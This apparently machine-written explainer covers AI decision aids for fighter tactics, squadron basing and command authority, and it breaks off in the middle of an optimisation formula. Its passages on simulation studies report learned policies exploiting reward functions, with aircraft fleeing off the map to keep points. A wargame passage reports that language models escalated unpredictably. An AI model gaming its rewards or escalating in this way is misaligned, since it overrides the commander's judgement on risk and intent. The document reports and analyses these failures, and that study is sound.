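# AI advice on fighter squadron tactics and deployment, and the authority of human commanders

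## How fighter units are commanded and where an AI could advise

Air forces are developing software that recommends how fighter aircraft should form up, which aircraft should take which task, and which airfields their squadrons should use. These decision aids work out options from data on aircraft, fuel, weapons, bases and threats, and often rank them. An officer with the authority to give the order then accepts, alters or rejects the options. In the US Air Force, that officer may be anyone from a pilot leading four aircraft to a general responsible for a whole theatre. The value of the advice depends a good deal on who receives it and how long they have to think.

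Suppose an attack craters the runway of a fighter base while twelve of its aircraft are in the air. Someone in the chain of command must decide where they land and what they do next. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes this as a standard Air Force task, which the service gave to both people and software in late 2025.

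The twelve fighters fly in three flights, each usually made up of four aircraft under one lead pilot. They belong to a squadron, which has roughly a dozen to two dozen aircraft with their crews. The squadron belongs to a wing, which groups several squadrons and their support under one commander. The air component commander, the senior airman in the theatre, ranks above the wing and works through the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs air operations there. Air battle managers are officers who link that headquarters to the pilots. They direct aircraft during operations from a ground radar post or an airborne one such as AWACS, a large radar aircraft.

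### Who decides where the aircraft land

The flight lead has the least time to decide. If the flight has only enough fuel to reach one open runway, it goes there, and no headquarters can contribute much to that decision.

If several airfields are within reach, the battle manager has the better view because they can see the other traffic and the tankers, but that doesn't give them the authority to order where the aircraft go. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), an AWACS crew routinely manages refuelling and directs aircraft, but it can divert fighters from missions against enemy aircraft when it carries a command element with authority from above. A mission commander, an aviator who leads one large mission from planning through execution, may decide what the twelve do next. Mission commanders usually don't command a unit. They act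 on authority delegated by the air component commander, which may include moving aircraft to a more urgent task. Changes to the wider day's flying come from the air operations centre, and the air component commander has the final say over them.

The wing commander runs the base but has less say over its squadrons' combat missions than an outsider might expect. The wing's staff know how long repairs will take and how much fuel is left, but American practice has been to assign combat forces to the theatre commander and leave the levels below to administer, train and equip them. A separate theatre staff plans which units go to which bases, and its logistics officers find the fuel, munitions and maintenance those units need.

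People have managed larger versions of this problem without AI. When an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010, the American headquarters for military airlift rerouted more than 600 missions carrying over 47,000 people. The U.S. Air Force uses the episode to illustrate battle management, its term for directing forces during an operation within the commander's intent and accepted level of risk.

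It also separates battle management from control. People commonly say that an AWACS crew "controls" fighters, but in doctrine control is an authority that one commander delegates to another, and the crew is doing battle management. A program could therefore do much of a battle manager's work without holding any authority.

### The tasking order, intent and central control

The twelve pilots took off under an air tasking order, the daily document that assigns missions to units across the theatre. One division of the air operations centre writes the order and another amends it during the day. An attack on a base immediately invalidates part of the order, because the order assumes that certain aircraft will return there, refuel and fly again.

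Commander's intent is a short statement of purpose, desired result and acceptable risk that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1 Mission Command* says airmen at every level should be comfortable making decisions based on this intent, including when they lose touch with higher headquarters. Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) quotes the service's warning that subordinates may not make decisions outside their commander's legal authorities or take unnecessary risks.

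For decades, American airmen described the arrangement as centralised control and decentralised execution. One airman allocates scarce aircraft across the theatre, and the people flying the missions settle the details. In 2021 the Air Force changed the formula to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023) considers this a radical break with a tenet that had stood for over 45 years, while Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* treats it as an evolution of that tenet. The substantive change is distributed control, under which the air component commander gives a subordinate commander the authority to plan, prepare, run and assess an operation. Previously, the subordinate mostly carried out a plan made at the centre.

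The 7440th Composite Wing worked this way in the Gulf War of 1990–1991, long before the phrase existed. The theatre's air headquarters gave the wing three broad tasks in northern Iraq and let its commander decide how to carry them out. The wing wrote its own tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day, though headquarters could still step in by exception. If the wing had lost a runway, its commander could have reworked most of the plan on the spot.

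The U.S. Air Force still prefers centralised control through the theatre air operations centre, with distributed control for particular conditions. Practice has lagged behind doctrine before. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the service's admission that its doctrine favoured decentralised execution while recent decades had "typified centralization at all levels". Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, who then led the Air Force team modernising command and control, expects a Pacific war to create pressure to decentralise. In the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat*, recorded in 2024, he compared past air campaigns to a symphony orchestra rehearsed under one conductor, and future ones to a jazz ensemble whose players share only a general idea of the piece. He was describing a war in which aircraft are spread over 69 locations and have lost the main communications link and its first two backups.

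Advisory software could help centralise or decentralise decisions. Commanders at a headquarters who can see every aircraft and generate a plan for each will be tempted to decide for each. But wings lack the staff to run a full planning process of their own, and software might supply some of what is missing; the doctrine publication lists AI among the aids to decentralised decisions. The Mitchell Institute's *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* argues for sharing information widely while keeping it separate from decision authority, so that a general who can see the damaged base does not end up picking the runway. That separation depends on commanders enforcing it, because software will not do so on its own.

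### Seconds, minutes and weeks

Advice is useful only if it arrives before the decision is made. A flight lead has seconds to choose a formation or a turn and cannot read a ranked list of options, so the advice has to be a single cue and the software must have learned its answers beforehand, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that earn a high numerical reward. Its behaviour depends on the reward its engineers wrote, so a program rewarded only for saving fuel might send all twelve fighters to the nearest airstrip, even if it had no weapons or mechanics to prepare them for another flight.

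The staff have minutes to regroup the twelve for a new mission. They may need a new force package, which is a group of aircraft with different roles, such as fighters, jammers and tankers, assembled for one mission. Or they may need a whole course of action, which is a complete plan proposed to a commander for decision. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account of its late-2025 experiment, describes a course of action as a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent, and gives moving aircraft to other bases as an example. Staff in that experiment typically needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while software needed less than one.

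Some planning tools of this kind use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets it read a briefing and draft a plan in ordinary sentences. It can also produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, reported none, but told Henley that the risk remains where a model has not been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

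Decisions about deployment and basing take hours to weeks. Moving the squadron means moving fuel, munitions, spare parts and mechanics, so a bad plan is hard to undo. But the staff have time to question it, for example by rerunning it with a runway repair taking twice as long as the engineers promised.

These decisions affect one another. A battle manager with minutes to decide where four fighters should land may send them to the closest open airfield, which may leave the squadron's planners with aircraft two islands away from their missiles. A tool that covers only one timescale will miss problems that arise on another.

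### The Transformational Model

To judge whether software helps with a decision, one must first define the decision. The US Air Force's Transformational Model attempts this by breaking command and control into separate decisions that software might assist. Colonel Jonathan Zall, an air battle manager by background, led its development from 2022. He told Morgan Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that calling battle management an art tends to end the conversation just where science could contribute. In its *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), the Air Force made the related complaint to industry that engineering diagrams often showed battle management as an opaque box with little or no structure inside.

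DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* counts 52 subfunctions in the model, each describing one choice a person makes and the information it requires. They are divided among battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, which has 13. Clayton's 2024 account gave the same number for battle management, and 12 for planning, but divided the model into eight decision domains, most of which his team had not yet broken down. The request to industry also described its models as drafts, so the totals are provisional.

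In the version that DefenseScoop describes, each step uses the result of the one before. "Perceive actionable entity" determines whether an object of interest should become a target, "match effectors" picks the best available weapon system for it, and "generate battle courses of action" plans the operation around that pairing. The functions also cover actions other than attack, despite this wording. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, "perceive actionable entity" covers which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards any entity, including resupply.

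For the damaged base, the first of the three steps might be to pick out a flight that is short of fuel and find out what help is available. The second would be to pair the flight with a tanker or an open runway. The third would be to combine those pairings into plans for all twelve aircraft, perhaps one that saves the afternoon's mission and another that gives it up to keep more fighters ready for the next day.

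None of those plans can be flown as it stands. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund described it to SIGNAL Media as "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". In the damaged-base case, somebody still has to secure the tanker, clear the airspace, confirm that the receiving airfield has room, amend the tasking order and tell every commander whose plans have changed. A program that produces ten good courses of action in a minute shortens one part of that work, but it may also add work because an officer then has ten plans to compare.

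Clayton saw an opportunity for separate software in each of the 25 battle-management and planning subfunctions. By early 2024 his team had measured the effect of new software on one of them, matching effectors, and he said they needed to repeat the exercise 24 more times. In the 2025 DASH experiments, battle managers worked with AI tools on three battle-management functions, one per event. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in the last event was ready for operational use.

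The whole method depends on decisions being independent, which is open to reasonable doubt. Clayton described the decision domains as "discreet [sic] and orthogonal", meaning separate and independent. Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who ran the acquisition side, said in the same conversation that war had become too complex for one input to give one predictable output. He argued that this complexity is why the problem needs dividing until each person faces one decision they can make. Around a damaged base, however, the decisions may affect one another. Sending a flight to one airfield uses fuel and parking space needed for another flight's plan, so good answers to each question separately can add up to a poor plan. Zall himself told DefenseScoop that the model is useful as a theory to experiment with, and that he was not sure it had yet transformed the Air Force's modernisation.

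### Software that advises and software that acts

An advisory program shows its output on a screen, and nothing moves until a person with authority gives an order. A program that acts sends output that takes effect without that order, such as a command to an aircraft's flight controls or a message that reroutes a flight. Both can run the same calculation, but they differ in what the output connects to.

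Two common terms describe the person's role. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, so the twelve fighters hold their course until an officer accepts the new airfield. A human is on the loop when the software can act without approval while a person supervises and can intervene. In that case, the fighters turn towards the new airfield unless the officer stops them.

Air Force officers do not always use the terms this way. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps to build the decision, while a human on the loop is left with "some final decisions" after the computer has made, sorted and sequenced all the recommendations. Both cases count as in the loop under the usual definition, because a person still decides. A claim that the service is moving people "on the loop" can therefore describe a much milder change than it seems to. Unlike the usual definition,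 though, Ohlund's takes account of how much of the thinking was done before the officer saw the recommendations.

The question is fairly new in practice. At the first DASH experiment, in April 2025, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the series, said that existing systems still placed the whole burden of complex decisions on people (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). He has also said that a human will always make the final decision. Brown is less categorical, saying that machines may take on decision-making roles in specific areas while people keep the final decisions that involve moral judgement, strategy and context. Current doctrine calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially over the use of force, but does not specify what level is appropriate for choosing a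 runway.

In Zall's picture of the finished system, battle managers use their normal tools while a combination of software services works "behind the glass", mostly out of sight, to supply them with options. Suppose those services assess 23 airfields for the twelve fighters and display three. The officer who picks one of the three has made the decision and answers for it, but the software has already ruled out the other twenty without giving anyone an order.

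## Simulation studies of machine-made formations and tactics

When software shows an officer three of 23 airfields, it has scored all 23, and planners can check those scores against fuel tables and repair estimates. They have far less evidence for checking a formation or tactic, because air forces seldom fight the kind of battle it is meant for. Researchers therefore simulate the battle, run software through it thousands of times and keep the behaviour that tends to win.

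Tactics developers used simulators before they had software that could learn. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how experts enter manoeuvres into a program called the Joint Air-to-Air Model, look at the outcome, make a change and run it again. The study uses reinforcement learning to automate this repetitive work, but limits the program to actions that a human pilot could be expected to take. Without such a limit, a program may settle on tactics that win in simulation but are useless as advice.

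### A commander policy above the policies that fly

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that turns what a program observes into an action. Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning arranges policies in two layers. Low-level policies control individual aircraft, and a commander policy picks which low-level policy each aircraft uses for the next short stretch of the fight.

Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, have published three versions of this design. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) and *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) both use a flat map with aircraft at constant altitude. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical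 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), published later in 2025, uses three dimensions and a more realistic flight model.

The number of possible actions explains the two layers. On the flat map of 2025, an aircraft has 13 possible turns and nine speeds, and can fire or hold its cannon and, if it carries them, its rockets. That makes 468 combinations for an aircraft with rockets and 234 for one without. A team of three, two of them with rockets, has about 51 million joint actions at every step, and a step usually lasts a tenth of a second. The commander policy has three options per aircraft, which makes 27 combinations for the whole team.

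The researchers train the low-level policies first. On the flat map, each type of aircraft has one policy for fighting and one for escaping. The three-dimensional version has three policies: engage (seek a good position), attack, and defend. All aircraft of one type share the same policies, so the number of aircraft can change without new training. The flat-map fighting policy trains on a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. The first opponents hover in place, the next move at random, and the next follow a script. The policy then fights an earlier copy of itself, and finally a mixture of earlier copies. Training against this mixture, known as league play, is meant to keep the policy from learning to beat only one opponent.

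After training the low-level policies, the researchers freeze them and train the commander policy on top, in fights of three against three. They use two neural networks, an actor that makes the choices and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The gap between the estimate and the actual reward determines how the actor changes. The critic, which is used only in training, receives data on the whole battle, while the actor receives data only on what is near its own aircraft. The aircraft exchange no messages about their plans, so any coordination they show comes from having trained together.

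### What the commander policy observes and when it is called

The program calls the "commander" policy separately for each aircraft, rather than once for the whole battle, and each call supplies only the position and movement of that aircraft and its nearest neighbours. In 2023 the neighbours were three opponents and two friendly aircraft. In the flat-map version of 2025 they were two of each, and in the three-dimensional version two opponents and one friendly aircraft. The flat-map policies output a single number, which means either "escape" or "fight this particular opponent". The three-dimensional policy chooses only between engage, attack and defend.

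On the flat map, the program calls the policy again after ten steps, or about a second. It does so earlier if an aircraft is shot down or is near the edge of the map, or if one side has gained a good firing position. The three-dimensional version allows at most 15 steps between calls, and its flight model advances a hundredth of a second per step. The policy makes decisions at the pace of a flight lead or faster, and nothing in the three papers resembles the choices of a squadron or wing commander, who has minutes or days to decide.

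None of the three produces a formation as a pilot would understand it, with a shape and a position for each member. The aircraft's relative positions are a by-product of separate choices about whom to fight and when to run. Someone who wanted formation advice from such a system would have to watch many simulated fights and look for a pattern.

In the 2025 flat-map version, the commander policy receives a reward of 1 point when one of its aircraft destroys an opponent. It loses 1 point when an opponent destroys one of its own and 2 when an aircraft leaves the map. The designers added a bonus of 0.1 for choices they considered sensible, such as sending a well-placed aircraft to fight or telling a badly placed one to escape, and a penalty of 0.1 for choosing an opponent that is no longer there. The three-dimensional version omits these small bonuses and penalties. A kill adds between 1 and 5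 points, depending on the attacker's position, and a loss or a crash subtracts 5.

Training then raises the expected sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The flat-map papers set γ at 0.95, which halves the value of a reward about 14 steps away. The three-dimensional paper uses 0.995, which halves it at about 138 steps. None of the reward functions has a term for fuel, for defending a base or for saving aircraft that the squadron will need the next day.

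### Win rates from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the commander policy improved results for small teams. As the researchers added aircraft, more fights ended in draws, and wins and losses became more even. They would have expected similar results without a commander policy, since both sides carried the same weapons. Their main explanation was that the policy received data on only three opponents at a time. They also suspected that opponents disrupted the coordination by switching at random from fighting to fleeing, and that the uneven mix of stronger and weaker aircraft contributed.

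The 2025 flat-map paper makes the main explanation less certain. Selmonaj and colleagues built 16 variants of the commander policy and ran each through 1,000 three-against-three fights. The best variant, which received data on the two nearest opponents, won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. The same variant with data on a third opponent won only 48.2 per cent. Widening the commander's view may therefore not solve the problem, though this doesn't settle the question for ten-against-ten battles, where two or three opponents are a small share of the enemy force.

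Other variants tested central control. A single network that observed and directed the whole team won at best 60.6 per cent of its fights, three percentage points less than the policy run separately for each aircraft. With 1,000 fights each, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Unlike that policy, the central network works only for the team size it trained on, which matters more in practice.

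The 63.7 per cent win rate was against opponents that had no commander policy. They flew with trained low-level policies, and the program randomly set them to fight about three times in four and to escape otherwise. When the opponents always fought, the win rate fell to nearly 50 per cent and losses rose. The policy won more than half its fights in even teams of up to five, and won about as often as it lost when outnumbered two to four or three to five. At ten against ten and 15 against 15, wins outnumbered losses, but most fights were draws even though the researchers doubled the time allowed.

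The three-dimensional study has the highest scores:

| Study | Teams | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, flat map, best variant | 3 v 3 | 63.7% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| 2025, three dimensions | 3 v 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 2025, three dimensions | 5 v 5 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 2025, three dimensions | 10 v 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% |

The aircraft, weapons, opponents and length of the fights all changed between the two papers, so the rise from 64 to 90 per cent in the table does not show progress. In the three-dimensional tests, Selmonaj and colleagues let each fight run ten times longer than in training, because the larger battles otherwise mostly ended in draws. The opponents again chose their behaviour at random, this time attacking 70 per cent of the time.

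The paper also tests a policy without the hierarchy, which won none of its fights and lost between 94 and 98 per cent of them. But that policy had to learn everything from scratch against opponents that already flew well, while the hierarchical one started with trained flying skills and benefited from the curriculum and league play. The researchers chose not to remove these advantages one at a time, so I would not attribute much of the gap to the commander policy on this evidence.

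 The comparison that would matter to an air force is also missing, since no human flew or commanded in any of the three studies.

### RAND's mission planner and the trouble with rewards

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) at RAND, an American policy research institute, applied machine learning to mission planning. They connected open-source learning tools to AFSIM, a combat simulator that is standard in the US Defense Department, and tested the prototype on highly simplified missions pitting strike aircraft, jammers and decoys against ground-based air defences. The software learned cooperative tactics in which the strike aircraft took advantage of what the jammers and decoys did to the defences.

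It was also inefficient, and its learning was prone to collapse. The team saw proximal policy optimisation as a partial remedy. This algorithm limits how far each round of training can change the network, and the flat-map Swiss studies later used it. The team could not tell how much computing power they would need for a realistic problem with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

Zhang and colleagues warned that the reward function can change the software's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture risk and intent in it.

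In one of two examples from the flat-map study of 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues tried to improve the escape policy by rewarding aircraft for keeping their distance and flying fast. More aircraft were lost, many because they sped off the edge of the map. An aircraft could earn enough points in flight that its total stayed positive even after it was destroyed. When the researchers went back to using only penalties, the aircraft survived longer.

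The other example concerns friendly fire. The fighting policy already lost points for shooting down an aircraft on its own side. When the researchers penalised the victim as well, friendly fire fell, but the aircraft became more cautious and more fights ended in draws. The team kept the original reward, reasoning that accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat results. That is a reasonable engineering decision for a simulation, but in a real squadron the commander would expect to decide how many of their own pilots to risk.

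### A worked example: the price of an aircraft

Suppose planning software compares two plans. Plan A has a 0.8 chance of success and an expected loss of two aircraft. Plan B has a 0.6 chance of success and an expected loss of 0.5 aircraft. The software scores each plan as its chance of success minus w times its expected loss, where w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

Plan A scores 0.8 − 2w and plan B scores 0.6 − 0.5w, where w is the weight. The scores are equal when w is about 0.13. With the same aircraft, enemy and forecasts, plan A leads by 0.60 to 0.55 at a weight of 0.10, but plan B leads by 0.525 to 0.50 at 0.15.

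The inverse of the weight w is the number of aircraft one would give up for guaranteed success. The tipping point corresponds to 7.5 aircraft, and an engineer who enters 0.10 because it is a round number has valued success at ten. Whoever sets w makes part of the commander's choice, possibly months before the mission and without knowing its purpose. The commander cannot see that this has happened if the screen shows only "Plan A, recommended".

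Errors in the simulator can also reverse the ranking. If plan A's real chance of success is 0.7, the tipping point drops to about 0.07, and a commander who had chosen a weight of 0.10 would see the wrong plan ranked first.

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Two expected losses could mean losing two aircraft every time, or losing eight one time in four and none otherwise. The formula treats these as equal, even though losing eight aircraft would leave a squadron of twelve unable to fight as a unit.

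The Swiss systems' rewards include values of this kind. On the flat map of 2025, the commander policy's reward gives equal weight to one of its own aircraft and one of the enemy's. In the three-dimensional version, the attack policy can gain 10 points for a kill and loses 5 if its aircraft is destroyed, while the commander policy above it can gain at most 5 and also loses 5, so the two layers were trained with different relative values for aircraft.

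### Learning against optimisation in route planning

Operations research is the older planning method. An analyst writes down an objective and limits, and a program computes the best solution it can find. Like reinforcement learning, this method needs a weight for losses, but the weight is written in a formula that another analyst can read.

Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, another RAND study, compared AI with optimisation for routing a single force package into defended airspace. AI typically did worse, which didn't surprise the team because optimisation is made for well-posed problems of that sort. But optimisation solves a fixed problem, and a threat that appears halfway along the route changes the problem. Learned policies coped better with change.

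Given that result, they recommended a modest use for learning. A trained policy can propose a new route in seconds rather than minutes, and even if the route is not the best available, it gives staff time to work out a better one by their usual methods. For now, they would apply this to uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the routes. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view after assessing risk, and advise the Defense Department to begin with narrow AI on small problems.

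This suggests using an optimiser to plan the day's flying for the twelve fighters from the damaged base, and using a learned policy, if at all, only for the first minute after the runway is hit.

### Language models as planners

Language models need no simulator to produce a military plan. In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory described an early example, COA-GPT. It used a language model to turn a written mission and information about the terrain and forces into courses of action within seconds. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a military scenario built on the computer game StarCraft II. The models of that time are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest, but newer tools still follow a similar pattern of drafting, commenting and redrafting.

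In the same year, the US government asked small companies for ways to automate the development of courses of action, according to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025). The paper reports that AI tools have reached the general staff level of the Defense Department, but that automation remains hard to introduce at scale at lower tactical levels. Short-staffed wings would most welcome help at those lower levels.

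A language model also makes the problem of the loss weight harder. It may give fluent reasons for recommending plan A over plan B, but there is no explicit w to look up. How it trades success against losses depends on its training data, its instructions and the wording of the question. A commander could try to estimate the weight by posing the same choice many times with different losses and noting where the answer changes. If the answer also changes with the phrasing, the model has no stable weight for aircraft losses.

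### Wargames and escalation

Researchers have used wargames to look for escalation by AI models. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worked with Juan-Pablo Rivera and others on a 2024 study in which five language models each played the governments of simulated countries. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), she discusses why AI models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

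How far this carries over to fighter squadrons is uncertain. The simulated governments could choose freely among diplomatic and military moves, whereas a program asked to choose among three runways has little room to escalate. Broader questions are more worrying. "Where should these four aircraft land?" is fairly safe, but "How should we respond to the attack on the base?" is open-ended in the way Schneider describes, and a staff officer in a hurry could easily type the second when the first would do.

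The US Air Force intends to use AI much more widely in its wargames. In November 2025 it asked industry for systems in which software agents represent every entity in a game and play against one another, against people or alongside them. A year later Eliahu Niewood, the department's director of studies and analysis, said that the tools it uses to explore its own courses of action would work equally well for the enemy's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports that he admitted the service does not really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own forces. Niewood thought software personas of commanders and operators might help.

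China appears to have had a similar idea. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" that imitated the experience and personality of human commanders in simulated wargames, and that they had confined it to the laboratory. A newspaper report is weak evidence of how well the program commands, but it does suggest that both countries see a use for AI commanders as practice opponents. This use is safer than advising human commanders because a bad decision can only lose a game.

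Even following a wargame has proved difficult. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine days of 20 hours each. Analysts fed game data into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and compared its findings with their own. Compton and colleagues warn that such tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered and to separate important developments from noise. Using the tools also required more computers, specialists and floor space. An AI advising a commander would also have to pick out the important developments, and do so before the outcome was known.

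### Fidelity and its cost

Every result so far depends on how closely the simulated battle resembles a real one. On the flat map, aircraft cannot climb or dive, and the program is given the position of every aircraft. The three-dimensional study uses JSBSim, an established flight simulator, and models two real types of aircraft. The researchers deliberately left out missiles, which would have ended the close-range fights they wanted to study, so the 90 per cent win rate applies only to combat with guns.

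Some of the artificial features also affect what the software learns. In all three studies, an aircraft that crosses the edge of the map counts as lost, so the software spends part of its training learning to avoid a boundary that exists only in the simulation.

More realistic simulation requires more computing. The three-dimensional system trained on one 32-core processor. Each low-level policy took about ten hours for its first stage and up to 30 for each later stage, and each commander policy took up to 30. Training six low-level policies through four stages, plus two commander policies, would take up to 660 hours, or nearly four weeks if the runs were done one after another. Black and Darken (2024) warn that training time often grows exponentially as scenarios become more complex and agents receive more information. A simulator with missiles, jamming, tankers and damaged runways might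 need far more than a few extra weeks.

Live flying can show whether a policy trained in a simulator still controls a real aircraft, but not whether the simulated enemy was realistic.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Software that trains against copies of itself becomes good at fighting opponents that behave as it does, and the Swiss tests drew their opponents from the same family of policies. In the flat-map study of 2025, aircraft under the fighting policy sometimes fled, even off the map, when they heavily outnumbered the enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues attributed this to too little training in lopsided fights and expected other unusual situations to cause poor decisions too. A person watching would notice this error immediately but might mistake a subtler one for a clever tactic.

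Zhang and colleagues noted that very few real missions have flown against air defences, compared with the amounts of data that machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded, so software can't learn much about failure from them. There is even less data on China. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, dean of the Mitchell Institute, pointed out to Niewood that China has fought no major regional conflict in recent times that the United States could observe. Niewood agreed that adversaries may think differently and use their technology differently, and Losey reports that the Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI. Until that work produces something to test against, a high win rate in simulation only measures success against the programmers' assumptions about the enemy.

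### Explaining a learned tactic

A commander who receives an unfamiliar tactic will want to know why it works. The hierarchical design makes a partial explanation possible, because the program can record which low-level policy each aircraft used. In the three-dimensional study, attack made up 76 per cent of the aircraft's choices in three-against-three fights and 72 per cent in ten-against-ten fights, while defence rose from 4 to 7 per cent. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as growing caution in larger battles.

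The same study trained a second commander policy with a different algorithm and the same rewards. This policy attacked much less often than the first, but it became more aggressive as the teams grew, choosing to attack 56 per cent of the time in the small fights and 61 per cent in the large ones. It won 88 per cent of the small fights and 80 per cent of the large ones, only two or three points behind the first policy. The two policies adjusted to a bigger battle in opposite directions and did almost equally well. An officer who had seen only one of them might have concluded that bigger battles call for more caution, or for more aggression, depending on which policy it was.

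Counting how often the policy picks each option does not explain why it made any particular choice. The researchers suggest examining the conditions under which it picks each one, but leave that for later work.

Li and Castor, in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, studied machine-learning models that predict who will win simulated two-against-two fights, flown by software agents from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The aim is to find new tactics and analyse the agents' errors. A fight that ends against the prediction deserves a closer look, since the agent may have found a new tactic or exploited a fault in the simulator. Deciding which requires someone who knows air combat. Scholl and colleagues make the same point about mission planning, where people unfamiliar with the field might not recognise undesirable behaviour and so could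 not write a reward that prevents it.

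## Planning models for basing and deploying squadrons

Planners deciding where to base a squadron need runway lengths, fuel stocks, repair times and shipping schedules, not a simulated dogfight. Most of this data has already been recorded, but the number of possible combinations makes planning difficult. Four squadrons and ten airfields allow 10,000 assignments if squadrons can share an airfield, and planners must also decide where to send the fuel, weapons, crews and maintainers. All of these have to arrive together, because a fighter with no missiles, or with missiles that nobody there can load, can't fight but can still be attacked. The enemy may also close some of the airfields once the move has begun.

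### Dispersal and what it costs

For decades the US Air Force flew mainly from large forward bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operational Imperative No. 5* (2023). Adversaries can now find and strike those bases from far away. The service has responded with agile combat employment, which means launching, recovering and maintaining aircraft from many small, scattered airfields. These airfields also complicate the enemy's planning and give commanders more options, according to Mulgund's *Command and Control for Agile Combat Employment*. The Air Force released its first doctrine publication on the practice in December 2021 (Hadley, *Air Force Releases First Doctrine Note on Agile Combat Employment*, 2021).

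Dispersing a squadron reduces the number of sorties (single flights by single aircraft) it can fly, even if the enemy never attacks. *Assessing Agile Combat Employment for the Pacific Air Forces* (Mills, Costello and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. A small detachment has fewer spare aircraft to replace one that breaks down. Repairs also take longer, because either the aircraft must travel to a workshop or the mechanics must travel to the aircraft. The study used plausible but hypothetical maintenance times, so it is better evidence that dispersal reduces sorties than of how large the reduction is.

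Suppose, hypothetically, that 24 fighters can fly 48 sorties a day from one large base but only 36 from three small ones. The enemy can attack one base a day and has a probability p of closing it. The large base then yields 48(1 − p) sorties on average and the small ones yield 36 − 12p, so dispersal gives more sorties on average only if p is greater than one third. But a commander who needs at least 20 sorties every day might disperse at a much lower probability, because a successful attack leaves 24 sorties from the small bases and none from the large one.

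If the enemy can attack all three small bases, each with probability p of success, the average from dispersal falls to 36(1 − p), which is always below the large base's figure. Dispersal therefore raises the average only if the enemy has too few missiles to attack every airfield, which is an intelligence estimate. Blackstone, in *ACE Gets Light and Lean*, criticizes the practice on other grounds, calling it a "flawed concept" for a war against a comparable power in the Western Pacific unless the Air Force combines it with other concepts.

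Dispersed squadrons are also hard to supply. *Unraveling the Complex Logistics in Support of Agile Combat Employment (ACE) Operations* (Zuhlsdorf, Lynch and Drew, 2026) points out that Indo-Pacific airfields are far apart, so supplies must travel long distances, yet the airfields are still within the enemy's range. In a 2025 Pacific exercise, the Air Force tried dispersal on a much larger scale than before, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that planners had to improvise solutions to the logistics problems.

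### How an optimiser states the problem

An analyst giving this problem to an optimiser first lists the decisions. In a simple version, x equals 1 if a particular squadron goes to a particular base and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst then writes constraints so that each squadron goes to one base, no base receives more aircraft than it can park, and the squadrons at a base don't use more fuel, weapons or maintainers than it will have. The limit on maintainers may be the tightest. *Airmen Confused and Understaffed for Elements of ACE, Report Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a RAND finding that the US Air Force will struggle to get enough support staff for its dispersed units.

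The objective is to make this sum as large as possible:

V = Σ v·x

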